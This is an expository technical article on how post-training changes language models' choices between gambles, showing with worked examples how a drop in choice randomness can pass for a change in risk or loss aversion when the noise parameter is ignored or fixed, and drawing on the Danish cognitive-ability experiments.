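# Telling preference change from lost choice randomness in post-trained language models

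## Background: preference parameters, noise parameters and post-training

Economists estimate a person's attitude to risk by offering a series of choices between gambles and fitting a formula, called a choice model, to the answers. Researchers now do the same with large language models, in part because people have begun to let these systems make real decisions. For example, customers of the trading platform Robinhood can authorise AI agents to trade for them (Marks and Vollberg, 2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*). A choice model uses the options' features and a few parameters to calculate the probability that an agent chooses each option. Preference parameters describe the trade-offs an agent makes, such as how much expected return it gives up to avoid risk. A noise parameter describes how reliably the agent chooses the option it values more.

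The distinction matters when comparing two versions of a language model, such as those before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The versions may have the same indifference points, the option values at which each choice is 50/50, and differ only in how reliably they choose the better option elsewhere. Their trade-offs are then the same, but an analyst who omits the noise parameter, or fixes it at one value for both versions, can still get different fitted preferences because another parameter has to account for the difference in reliability.

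### Utility, risk aversion and loss aversion

A choice model starts by assigning each option a number, its utility V. For a gamble, V is usually the expected utility, which is the sum of each possible payoff's utility u multiplied by its probability. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) fits expected-utility models to language models' choices. If u is the square root of the payoff, a 50% chance of £100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. This is the same as £25 for certain, although the gamble pays £50 on average. An agent who would swap the gamble for a certain amount below its average payoff is risk averse, and any concave u (one that flattens as payoffs grow) produces this behaviour. Constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility, u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), has a parameter r that adjusts the degree of flattening. Here r = 0 means indifference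 to risk, r = 0.5 gives the square root up to a constant factor, and a negative r means a taste for risk.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use a simpler form for investment portfolios:

V = μ − bR

Here μ is the expected return, R is the mean squared return (the variance plus μ²), and b is the risk-aversion coefficient. The study's sample question is a choice between portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. R is therefore 125 for A and 544 for B. Since B's expected return is higher by 7 and its R is higher by 419, an agent prefers B if b is below 7/419, or about 0.017. The twelve language models in the study had estimates of b between 0.003 and 0.011, so all of them were risk averse but would still be expected to prefer B.

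Measuring loss aversion requires gambles in which the agent can lose. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, a gain of x is worth x^α and a loss of x is worth −λx^α, where α sets the curvature and λ is the weight on losses. With α set to 1 for simplicity, a coin flip that wins £10 or loses £5 has a value of 5 − 2.5λ, so an agent accepts it if λ is below 2 and rejects it if λ is above 2. Marks and Vollberg cite two human benchmarks for λ, one on each side of this threshold: 2.25 in the canonical estimate and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. For the nine post-trained language models whose choices they fitted, λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

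### The logistic choice rule

On utility alone, an agent would choose the better option every time, by however little it was better. People do not behave like this and neither do language models, so choice models add a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The most common one is logistic:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(V_A − V_B)))

The factor k is the choice precision, which many papers call the inverse temperature. At k = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as k grows without limit the agent always takes the option with the higher utility, as *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) sets out for the same rule. It is easier to see what k does after taking logarithms:

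log(P(A)/P(B)) = k(V_A − V_B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds gap, which is zero when the two utilities are equal, whatever the value of k. Doubling k doubles every log-odds gap but leaves every indifference point unchanged, which is what "pure rescaling" means.

Two of the language models that Buchanan and Foster fitted come close to this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 14B have the same risk aversion to three decimals, b = 0.003, but their precisions are 0.311 and 0.632. On the sample question, the utility difference in favour of B is about 5.7, and the formula gives a probability of choosing B of 86% for the smaller model and 97% for the larger. If B's expected return were lowered to about 5.9% and the rest of the question stayed the same, the probability would be 50% for both models. These are models of different sizes, not two stages of one model, but two checkpoints (saved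 versions from different stages of training) could differ in the same way.

The precision k converts units of utility into log-odds, so its value depends on how the analyst measures utility. If the analyst enters returns as fractions instead of percentages, k changes by a factor of a hundred even though the choices are the same. Precisions from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

The logistic rule also has a reading in terms of noise, known as the random-utility model. Suppose that the agent does always take the better option, but that each utility first receives a random disturbance, drawn afresh for every choice:

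U_A = V_A + ε_A/k and U_B = V_B + ε_B/k

Option A wins when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than k(V_A − V_B), so higher precision is equivalent to smaller noise. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the formula above gives the probability that A wins.

Adding noise to utilities has a known defect, in that a more risk-averse agent can choose the safer option less often. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* uses the example of 2 for certain against an even chance of 10 or 1. Under CRRA utility with k = 10, an agent with r = 3 takes the certain option 78% of the time. An agent with r = 10 takes it only 63% of the time, because a high r shrinks the difference between the two utilities and the noise has more effect. The economists Jose Apesteguia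 and Miguel Ballester drew attention to such reversals in 2018 and favoured random-parameter models, which place the noise in the risk coefficient itself. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) notes that these models avoid the reversal in choices between two options but have difficulty when one gamble dominates the other. If every utility function in the family ranks the dominated gamble lower, no draw of the coefficient can produce a mistake. Buchanan and Foster keep the additive noise and require V to be linear in the risk parameter, as μ − bR is, so that the utility difference moves in one direction as b rises.

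The names and symbols for these parameters vary between papers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, describe 20 language models with a precision parameter they call decisiveness. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) uses an inverse temperature alongside risk aversion and loss aversion. The letter β stands for risk aversion in one of the works below and for precision in two others, and the meaning of λ also varies.

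| Work | Risk attitude | Loss aversion | Choice precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | β | none | κ/τ |
| Wang and colleagues | θ | λ, in prospect theory only | β |
| Ge and colleagues | σ (higher means risk seeking) | λ | β |
| *Developmental trajectories* | α | λ | μ |
| *Stochastic Monotonicity* | θ | none | λ |

### How a language model makes a one-token choice

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits u into probabilities:

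P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

The model then samples a token from these probabilities. The number τ is the decoding temperature. Values close to zero put nearly all the probability on the token with the highest logit, and very high values spread it almost evenly over the vocabulary.

Buchanan and Foster end their question with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice. The sum over the vocabulary cancels in the ratio of P(A) to P(B), so the log-odds gap is (u_A − u_B)/τ. Other tokens can take a good deal of the probability (about a quarter for Llama 3.1 70B), but this does not affect the ratio. They prove that softmax sampling is exactly equivalent to a random-utility model in which Gumbel noise of scale τ is added to each logit and the token with the highest total is chosen. Unlike with a human subject, the analyst can read the logits directly if the model's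 weights are public. The logits are the same each time for the same prompt, so all of the randomness comes from the final draw.

The proof concerns the noise only. That the logits follow a utility function at all is a further assumption, which Buchanan and Foster write as u = κV plus a term common to all options in the question. The logit scale κ belongs to the language model and is a product of its training. For the seven open-weight models the assumption held up fairly well: mean-risk utility accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variance in logit gaps, after a correction for position bias (the tendency to pick an option for its label or place in the list). Substituting it into the log-odds gap gives

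log(P(A)/P(B)) = (κ/τ)(V_A − V_B)

and a comparison with the logistic rule shows that k = κ/τ. Sampled choices reveal only this quotient. A language model with a logit scale of 0.6, sampled at τ = 1, chooses just like one with a logit scale of 0.3 sampled at τ = 0.5. If the analyst knows τ, multiplying the fitted k by it recovers κ. Without that knowledge no number of additional samples will separate the two, whereas an analyst who has the raw logits can ignore τ altogether.

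For this reason, a comparison of two versions needs the same known temperature for both, and τ = 1 is the natural value because k then equals κ. Buchanan and Foster use τ = 1 and turn off top-p truncation, a common setting that breaks the formula by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Ge and colleagues also sample at temperature 1, ten times per question. Users of commercial systems may be unable to choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error for any non-default temperature, and a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message listing 1 as the only allowed value. A fit to such a system still yields k, but interpreting k as the logit scale requires assuming that the default setting is an ordinary softmax at τ = 1. Claude Opus 5 also reasons before it answers unless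 the user turns this off, and the one-token formula does not cover an answer that depends on sampled reasoning.

### The stages of post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces the base model, and any later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses comparisons between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these comparisons and then optimise the language model against it. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model on the comparisons directly. Many post-training recipes also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers to problems such as those in mathematics.

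"Before and after post-training" can refer to quite different treatments, because recipes vary widely in how much data each stage uses and in the order of the stages. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the early InstructGPT recipe at roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning and 100,000 prompts for each of the two later steps, while the later Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 verifiable prompts. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints for OLMo 2 7B, where reinforcement learning comes after DPO, and for Apertus 1.5 8B, where it comes before. The open *Olmo 3* (2025) release is especially useful for comparisons because several lines of post-training start from one base model, and one of them applies reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning first. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*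 (2026) uses 13 of the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

There is some reason in the mathematics of RLHF to expect both kinds of change. The standard objective, as Lambert gives it, is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a one-token choice the best solution to this problem is known:

new log-odds gap = old log-odds gap + (reward for A − reward for B)/w

where w is the weight on the penalty. If the reward differences happen to be proportional to the old gaps, with a positive factor, training is a pure rescaling and only the precision rises. If the rewards favour something else, such as caution for its own sake, the indifference points move. Real training stops short of this solution and probably includes few gambles among its prompts, so the formula cannot settle which of the two happened in a given model.

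### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For options with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and a 95/5 choice has 0.29 bits. Post-training often greatly reduces the entropy of a language model's outputs, an effect known as entropy collapse.

A rise in precision, k, may or may not explain a fall in entropy on a single question. If a language model moves from 73/27 to 95/5, its log-odds gap roughly triples, from 1.0 to 2.9, and a threefold rise in k would account for that with no change in preference. If it moves from 50/50 to 95/5, rescaling alone cannot explain the change, because the old gap was zero and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Either the indifference point has moved or something outside the utility function, such as position bias, has changed.

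## Measuring how much randomness post-training removed

How much entropy a model loses in post-training depends on the model, the training recipe and the prompt. The loss can come from sharper choices or from changed preferences, so an analyst also has to compare log-odds gaps on the same questions before and after training.

### Entropy before and after instruction tuning

Most measurements concern free text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of the output, where a one-token choice also occurs, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2.

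Much of this drop may come from more predictable wording. When Yang and colleagues gave a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant, its branching factor also fell quickly. They suggest that post-training steers the model toward predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. A model that always begins its reply with "Sure" has less entropy than one with a dozen possible openings, even if both choose identically between gambles.

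Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared instruction tuning with lowering the decoding temperature, which rescales the gaps between next-token logits. Lowering it from 1 to 0.8 multiplies every gap by 1.25. They ran base models at temperatures between 0.8 and 1, alongside the instruction-tuned versions, on 5,000 examples each of Wikipedia text, stories and code. For each setting they measured the entropy of the model's own text and its log loss on human text, which is high when the model gives low probability to what people wrote.

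Lower temperature and instruction tuning both reduced entropy and raised log loss. However, the temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar across model sizes, whereas instruction tuning removed more entropy from larger Qwen2.5 models than from smaller ones. Other model families did not show the same pattern. No standard temperature correction would therefore undo instruction tuning. Matching a tuned model's entropy and log loss by changing the temperature would also not prove that tuning was a rescaling, because both measures are averages that very different distributions can share.

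*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) comes closer to the problem of choice. Ansari asked language models for a random integer between 1 and N and calculated the probability of every answer without sampling. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of an integer's tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include cases where the model goes on to write "17". The calculation also adds the probabilities of the integer with and without a leading space, which most tokenisers treat as different tokens. Dividing by the total for all valid integers gives a distribution over those integers alone.

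In all 15 pairs, the instruction-tuned model chose integers less uniformly than its base model. The table shows five of these pairs for N = 30, with Ansari's entropies converted into an effective number of integers (30 for a uniform distribution and 1 for a fixed answer).

| Model | Effective number, base | Effective number, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 | 17 |
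| OLMo 2 7B | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.8 | 1.05 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 17 |

A pure rescaling preserves the order of the options, so the favourite should stay the same, but it changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. Some of these changes mean little, because an almost uniform base model has no strong favourite. The change is clearer in Gemma 3 4B, where the base model gave 5 a probability of 6.0% and 17 a probability of 3.1%, so the log-odds of 17 over 5 were about −0.7. The tuned model gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, which puts the same log-odds above 7, and multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a negative value into a positive one.

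The study's results for the endpoints, 1 and N, do resemble rescaling. Base models already chose them only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number between them, and the tuned models almost never chose them. But at N = 30, the median base model chose the round numbers 10 and 20 slightly more often than uniform sampling would (1.12 times), while the median tuned model chose them far less often (0.06 times). Training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to avoid endpoints and added a tendency to avoid round numbers. Part of the difference could still come from the prompts, because the base models' prompts included two worked examples, while the tuned models' prompts used a chat format with the start of the answer filled in.

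Entropy depends heavily on the prompt. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sampled 50 completions at temperature 1 for each of eight open prompts, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For all eight, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did and covered fewer topics. But a post-trained model can still have high entropy on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median entropy per token was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text outside the chat format (a nat is 1.44 bits). Its entropy was also higher on other models' answers to the same questions than on its own, a difference that the base model did not show.

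Entropy measured in ordinary chat is therefore a poor guide to how random a model's choices between gambles will be. The analyst has to measure it on the choice questions themselves, in the format the model will use to answer. Filling in the start of the answer may also affect entropy. G. and Lindsey gave models an open prompt and began the reply with a topic the prompt had not asked for. The post-trained model's entropy was higher than when the same opening followed a prompt about that topic, while the base model's was lower. A neutral opening such as "I choose Option" may not have this effect, but it is worth checking.

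### Where in post-training the randomness goes

Post-training stages other than RLHF can cause most of the loss of randomness, though people often attribute it to RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares three of the 7B Olmo 3 lines. It samples 16 answers per prompt and measures how far apart they are in meaning. This is a measure of diversity rather than entropy, though the two tend to rise and fall together. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

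| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines use the same three methods and end up with about the same diversity, but they lose it at different points in training. The study links this difference to the fine-tuning data, which came from only two teacher models for Think and from a wider set of sources for Instruct. RL-Zero loses very little diversity.

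Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When the study counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of Python exercises and 83% on a test of following instructions. The Python result is closer to what we would expect from a rise in choice precision, since a more precise agent makes fewer errors by its own standard. Choices between gambles usually have no correct answer to check this against, so the analyst has to infer the agent's standard from its choices.

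Researchers have studied entropy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly because developers worry that a model will stop exploring. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and found that entropy fell most on mathematics prompts but also fell on unrelated ones. Training that includes no gambles could therefore make a model's choices between gambles less random.

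Entropy does not always fall, however. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues used limits how much each update can change a token's probability. When they raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy increased during training. In another run, they added a term to the objective that kept entropy near its starting level, and the model finished with higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than it did without the term. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that attempts to prevent entropy collapse can cause an "entropy explosion", in which the model becomes too random to learn well. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the name of the training method whether entropy rose or fell.

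### Why training against a reward sharpens choices

The formula for the new log-odds gap in the previous section comes from maximising expected reward minus a penalty with weight w. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P_new/P_old) under the new model. For a single question the objective is

Σ P_new(y) × reward(y) − w Σ P_new(y) log(P_new(y)/P_old(y))

where y runs over the possible answers and the new probabilities must sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

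log P_new(y) = log P_old(y) + reward(y)/w + c

The constant c is the same for every answer, so subtracting the equation for option B from the equation for option A cancels it. This gives the earlier formula, in which training adds the reward difference, divided by w, to each old gap. Training therefore rescales all the gaps by a common factor only in the special case where the reward differences are proportional to the old gaps.

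Suppose a model's gaps on two questions are 1 and −1 before post-training, so it chooses A 73% of the time on the first and 27% on the second. If training adds 2 and −2, both gaps triple, to 3 and −3. The model favours the same options as before but more reliably, choosing A 95% of the time on the first question and 5% on the second. If training instead adds 2 to both gaps, they become 3 and 1. The model then chooses A 95% of the time on the first question and 73% on the second, where it used to favour B. If A is the safer gamble in both questions, the model has become more cautious.

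Average entropy falls from 0.84 bits to 0.28 in the first case and to 0.56 in the second. An analyst who saw only the entropies would know that the choices had become less random overall, but not that the preferences of one model had changed.

There is one reason to expect rewards to follow the old gaps to some extent. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), human annotators systematically prefer familiar, typical text, and this contributes to the loss of diversity. Typical text is roughly text to which the base model already gives high probability. If the reward is a × log P_old(y) plus a separate judgement of quality, the formula becomes

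new gap = (1 + a/w) × old gap + (quality of A − quality of B)/w

With a = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the familiarity bias alone would triple every gap. A smaller penalty weight w would sharpen the choices further, but it would also enlarge any shift in indifference points caused by the quality term. Annotators judge whole replies rather than choices between gambles, so it is unclear how far this argument applies to risk preferences.

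According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), real training can miss the ideal solution if the model cannot represent it. A small w then pushes the model towards a few valid answers, because concentrating on one of them is easy and earns nearly the full reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the best policy under a fixed reward always gives the highest-scoring answer. Yet diversity rose slightly during the Think line's reinforcement-learning stage, which had no KL penalty, so in practice it also matters when training stops.

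DPO uses the same formula in reverse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* defines the implicit reward of an answer as w times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. One can calculate this reward for any pair of checkpoints, however they were trained, and the formula then holds exactly. It therefore describes the change but does not predict it, and measuring the change requires data from both versions.

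### Regressing the new gaps on the old ones

A simple diagnostic follows from the distinction between adding and multiplying. The analyst puts the same choice questions to both versions of the model, averages each gap over the two orders of the options to remove position bias, and regresses the new gaps on the old ones. This diagnostic is derived from the logistic choice rule and is not an established test. It works best as a first look at the data before fitting preference parameters.

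The gaps need a consistent direction, for example always the riskier option over the safer one. With the mean-risk utility V = μ − bR, the old gap on a menu is k_old(Δμ − b_old ΔR), where Δμ and ΔR are the differences in expected return and in mean squared return. The new gap has the same form with k_new and b_new. Combining the two gives

new gap = (k_new/k_old) × old gap − k_new(b_new − b_old)ΔR

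If risk aversion has not changed, the last term disappears and all the points lie on a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the ratio of the two precisions, which measures how much randomness training removed. If risk aversion has changed, each point moves off the line by an amount proportional to ΔR.

The table below covers four invented menus. The old model has k = 1 and b = 0.005. One new version has three times the precision, another has twice the risk aversion, and the last has both changes.

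| | Δμ | ΔR | Old gap | k tripled | b doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu 1 | 1 | 400 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −9 |
| Menu 2 | 3 | 400 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Menu 3 | 0 | 200 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 |
| Menu 4 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | | | | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Intercept | | | | 0 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Distance from line | | | | 0 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |

The slope recovers the change in precision in all three cases. A slope above 1 means choices have become less random, a slope between 0 and 1 means they have become more random, and a negative slope means the model has on the whole reversed its preferences.

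A non-zero intercept means that the new model favours one kind of option even on menus where the old model was indifferent. Greater risk aversion produces a negative intercept here, but so would a fixed bonus for any option that the question describes as "guaranteed". The scatter around the line helps to distinguish these explanations. In the table, the points for the menus with ΔR = 400 fall below the line and those for ΔR = 200 above it, as a change in risk aversion predicts, whereas a fixed bonus would move all four points by the same amount. If the scatter has no relation to ΔR, the new model may be responding to something outside the utility function, or the measurements may be noisy.

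The relationship may also be curved. If the curve rises throughout and passes through the origin, every old indifference point remains one, even though no single multiplier describes the change.

The slopes in the table are clean because the old gaps in the chosen menus are uncorrelated with ΔR. With menus 1 and 4 alone, doubling b would change the gaps from −1 and 1 to −3 and 0. The slope would be 1.5, and part of the preference change would look like a rise in precision. Adding ΔR to the regression as a second explanatory variable avoids this when the menus vary enough. A formal test of equal preferences is needed to determine whether the remaining shift is larger than chance would produce.

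Errors in measuring the old gaps are a further problem, because they flatten the slope. In a regression with one explanatory variable, random error in that variable multiplies the expected slope by

variance of true old gaps / (variance of true old gaps + variance of error)

Errors in the new gaps add scatter but do not bias the slope in this way. Suppose the true old gaps are 1 and −1, as above, and the analyst estimates each from ten sampled answers, the number that Ge and colleagues collected per question. The true gaps have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of roughly 0.5, so a true slope of 3 would appear as about 2. If training had changed nothing, the estimated slope would be about 0.66, and the analyst might conclude that the model had become more random. With 100 answers per question, a true slope of 3 would appear as about 2.85. Another problem with small samples is that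 ten identical answers give an infinite estimate of the gap.

Reading the logits directly removes the sampling error, and the remaining arithmetic error is probably small at τ = 1. Ansari ran many of the same models on two machines with different number formats, and at that temperature the favourite integer was the same in 97% of comparisons. Even exact logits can reflect accidental features of a question's wording. If these effects differ between the two versions, they flatten the slope as sampling error does. Averaging over several wordings reduces this flattening.

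When only sampled answers are available, the analyst can randomly split the old model's answers into two halves and estimate every gap twice. The analyst then divides the covariance of the new gaps with one set of old estimates by the covariance between the two sets. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, sampling error does not flatten the resulting slope. This method does not correct for quirks of wording, which affect both halves alike.

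## How lost randomness passes for a preference change when noise is ignored or fixed

When an analyst leaves out the noise parameter or fixes its value, a language model whose choices become less random can appear either more or less risk averse, depending on the questions the analyst asked.

### Counting safe choices

The simplest measure of risk aversion is the number of times an agent picks the safer gamble in a list of ten choices. Each row offers a safer gamble and a riskier one, and the riskier gamble improves from row to row. An agent that makes no mistakes takes the safer gamble in the first s rows and the riskier one in the rest, so a higher s means greater risk aversion.

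Now suppose the agent tosses a coin on a share e of the rows. The coin picks the safer gamble half the time, so the expected number of safe choices is

(1 − e)s + 5e

Random answers move the count towards 5, and the count returns to s as they disappear. The table shows the effect of lowering e from 0.4 to 0 while preferences stay the same.

| True s | Count at e = 0.4 | Count at e = 0 | Apparent change |
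|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 3 | less risk averse |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 7 | 6.2 | 7 | more risk averse |

The same arithmetic can hide a real change. If training also raised the true s from 3 to 4, the count would rise only from 3.8 to 4, a fifth of the true shift.

The formula assumes that careless answers split evenly between the two gambles, which may not be true of a language model with a position bias. If the safer gamble always comes first and every careless answer goes to the first option, the count is (1 − e)s + 10e. For an agent with s = 7, the count then starts at 8.2 and falls to 7 as the careless answers disappear, so the agent seems to become less risk averse instead of more. Presenting each question in both orders restores the even split.

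### Fixing the precision

A choice model with a fixed precision has a similar problem. Suppose a language model has the mean-risk utility V = μ − bR, with b = 0.01 both before and after training. Training raises its true precision k from 1 to 3, but the analyst keeps k = 1 for both versions, perhaps because that value fit the old one.

On menu 1, the riskier option has an expected return higher by 2 and a mean squared return higher by 100, so its utility is higher by 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1. On menu 2, the differences are 1 and 200, so the riskier option's utility is lower by 1. Training therefore moves the log-odds of choosing the riskier option from 1 to 3 on menu 1 and from −1 to −3 on menu 2. The share of risky choices rises from 73% to 95% on menu 1 and falls from 27% to 5% on menu 2.

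If the analyst uses only menu 1, the fitted b has to satisfy

2 − 100b = 3

which gives b = −0.01. The new version appears to have acquired a taste for risk. With only menu 2, the equation is

1 − 200b = −3

and b = 0.02, so risk aversion appears to have doubled.

With both menus, no single value of b reproduces both gaps. Maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable, gives about 0.0125 if the data contain the same number of choices from each menu. The fit is poor. It predicts that the new version takes the riskier option 68% of the time on menu 1 and 18% on menu 2, while the true rates are 95% and 5%. An analyst who reports only the fitted b would miss this and see a modest, believable rise in risk aversion. A least-squares fit to the log-odds gaps gives 0.014, so the size of the error also depends on the fitting method.

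For a single menu, a short formula gives the error. Let t be the return difference divided by the risk difference, which is the value of b at which an agent would be indifferent between the two options. Setting the fitted gap equal to the true gap and rearranging gives

fitted b − t = (true k / fixed k) × (true b − t)

Tripling the precision therefore triples the distance between the fitted b and t. The fitted b moves up if the agent already prefers the safer option, because its true b is above t, and down if the agent prefers the riskier option, because its true b is below t. On menu 1, t is 0.02 and the true b is 0.01 below t, so the fitted b is 0.03 below t.

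With several menus, whether the fitted b rises or falls depends on the mix of menus. The maximum-likelihood b makes the predicted and observed choices match on one total: the risk difference times the probability of taking the riskier option, summed over all choices. In the example, training raised that probability by 22 percentage points on menu 1 and lowered it by 22 points on menu 2. Menu 2 has twice the risk difference, so the total fell and the fitted b rose. With the same model and training, but four questions like menu 1 for every one like menu 2, the fitted b would have dropped to about 0.007.

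Estimating one precision for both versions reduces the error but does not remove it. With equal amounts of data from each version and each menu, the shared k is about 1.7, which is too high for the old version and too low for the new one. The fitted b is then 0.009 before training and 0.011 after, so risk aversion still appears to rise by about a fifth.

### The same error in loss aversion

Suppose a language model can accept or reject a coin flip that wins 20 or loses 10, and rejecting it yields 0. With a loss-aversion parameter λ and no curvature, the gamble's utility is 10 − 5λ. If λ = 1.5, the utility is 2.5, so the model leans towards accepting.

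At a precision of 0.2 the log-odds gap is 0.5, and the model accepts 62% of the time. If training raises the precision to 0.8, the gap becomes 2 and the model accepts 88% of the time. An analyst who keeps k at 0.2 has to solve

0.2 × (10 − 5λ) = 2

and the answer is λ = 0. The trained model would seem to ignore losses altogether, although it weighs them exactly as it did before. The error of 1.5 is about twice the difference between the highest and lowest λ among the nine language models that Marks and Vollberg fitted. A smaller change in precision also matters, since a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would already lower the fitted λ from 1.5 to 1.25.

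A different bet leads to the opposite conclusion. If the coin flip wins 20 or loses 20, its utility is 10 − 10λ, or −5 at λ = 1.5, and the model leans towards rejecting it. After training, the gap is −4. With k still fixed at 0.2, the fitted λ is 3, so the model appears twice as averse to losses as it is.

Lost randomness makes the agent look less loss averse when the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss is above the true λ, as in the first bet, and more loss averse when the ratio is below it. An analyst who offers mostly attractive bets will therefore tend to conclude that training reduced loss aversion.

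### The Danish experiments

Economists ran into this problem when they asked whether cognitive ability affects risk aversion. Experiments with a representative German sample, Chilean high-school graduates and trainee truck drivers had found that people with lower test scores were more risk averse. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) suspected that lower scorers were instead answering more randomly, on lists of questions where random answers look like risk aversion.

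They tested this with two ten-row lists. Every gamble was a coin flip between two amounts in Danish crowns. On the early-switch list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50, and the riskier one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 60 in the top row to 220 in the bottom row. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier gamble in the third row, after two safe choices. If that person answers a share e of the rows at random, the expected number of safe choices rises to 2 + 3e. On the late-switch list, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45, and the riskier one paid 2 or an amount that rose from 40 to 215. A risk-neutral person makes five safe choices on this list, and a moderately risk-averse one makes more.

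*Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018), a later study of the same panel, estimated an average CRRA coefficient r of 0.25. Given the payoffs, an error-free person with this coefficient would make three safe choices on the early-switch list and seven on the late-switch list. These are the values of s that led to opposite conclusions in the earlier table, but here the same person produces both without any change in attitude to risk.

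Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults to take part online. Of those invited, 2,334 completed the experiment with the early-switch list in 2008, and 1,415 returned a year later for the late-switch list. Participants were paid according to one of their choices, drawn at random. Andersson and colleagues measured cognitive ability by how many of 20 pattern puzzles a person solved in ten minutes. They left out people who never switched between the gambles and those who rushed through the task, but found essentially the same results with these people included.

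People with higher scores made fewer safe choices on the early-switch list (a correlation of −0.085 among 1,611 people) and more on the late-switch list (+0.129 among 1,040). The signs were the same among the 793 people with usable answers to both lists (−0.121 and +0.096), so different samples cannot explain the reversal. A year passed between the lists, but it is hard to see why that would reverse the relationship between ability and real risk aversion. The journal version, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, also reports correlations of both signs.

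Education followed a similar pattern. After controlling for test scores, age and sex, people with at least four years of higher education made 0.43 fewer safe choices on the early-switch list than people with only basic schooling, and 0.39 more on the late-switch list. The second difference was only weakly significant.

Andersson and colleagues also predicted that, among people who answered both lists, the difference between the two counts would be larger for those with higher test scores, and the data supported this. Random answers pull both counts towards 5, which brings them closer together. For a person with r = 0.25, the counts are 3.8 and 6.2 if 40% of the answers are random, a difference of 2.4. With no random answers, the difference is 4. A real change in risk aversion would normally move both counts in the same direction.

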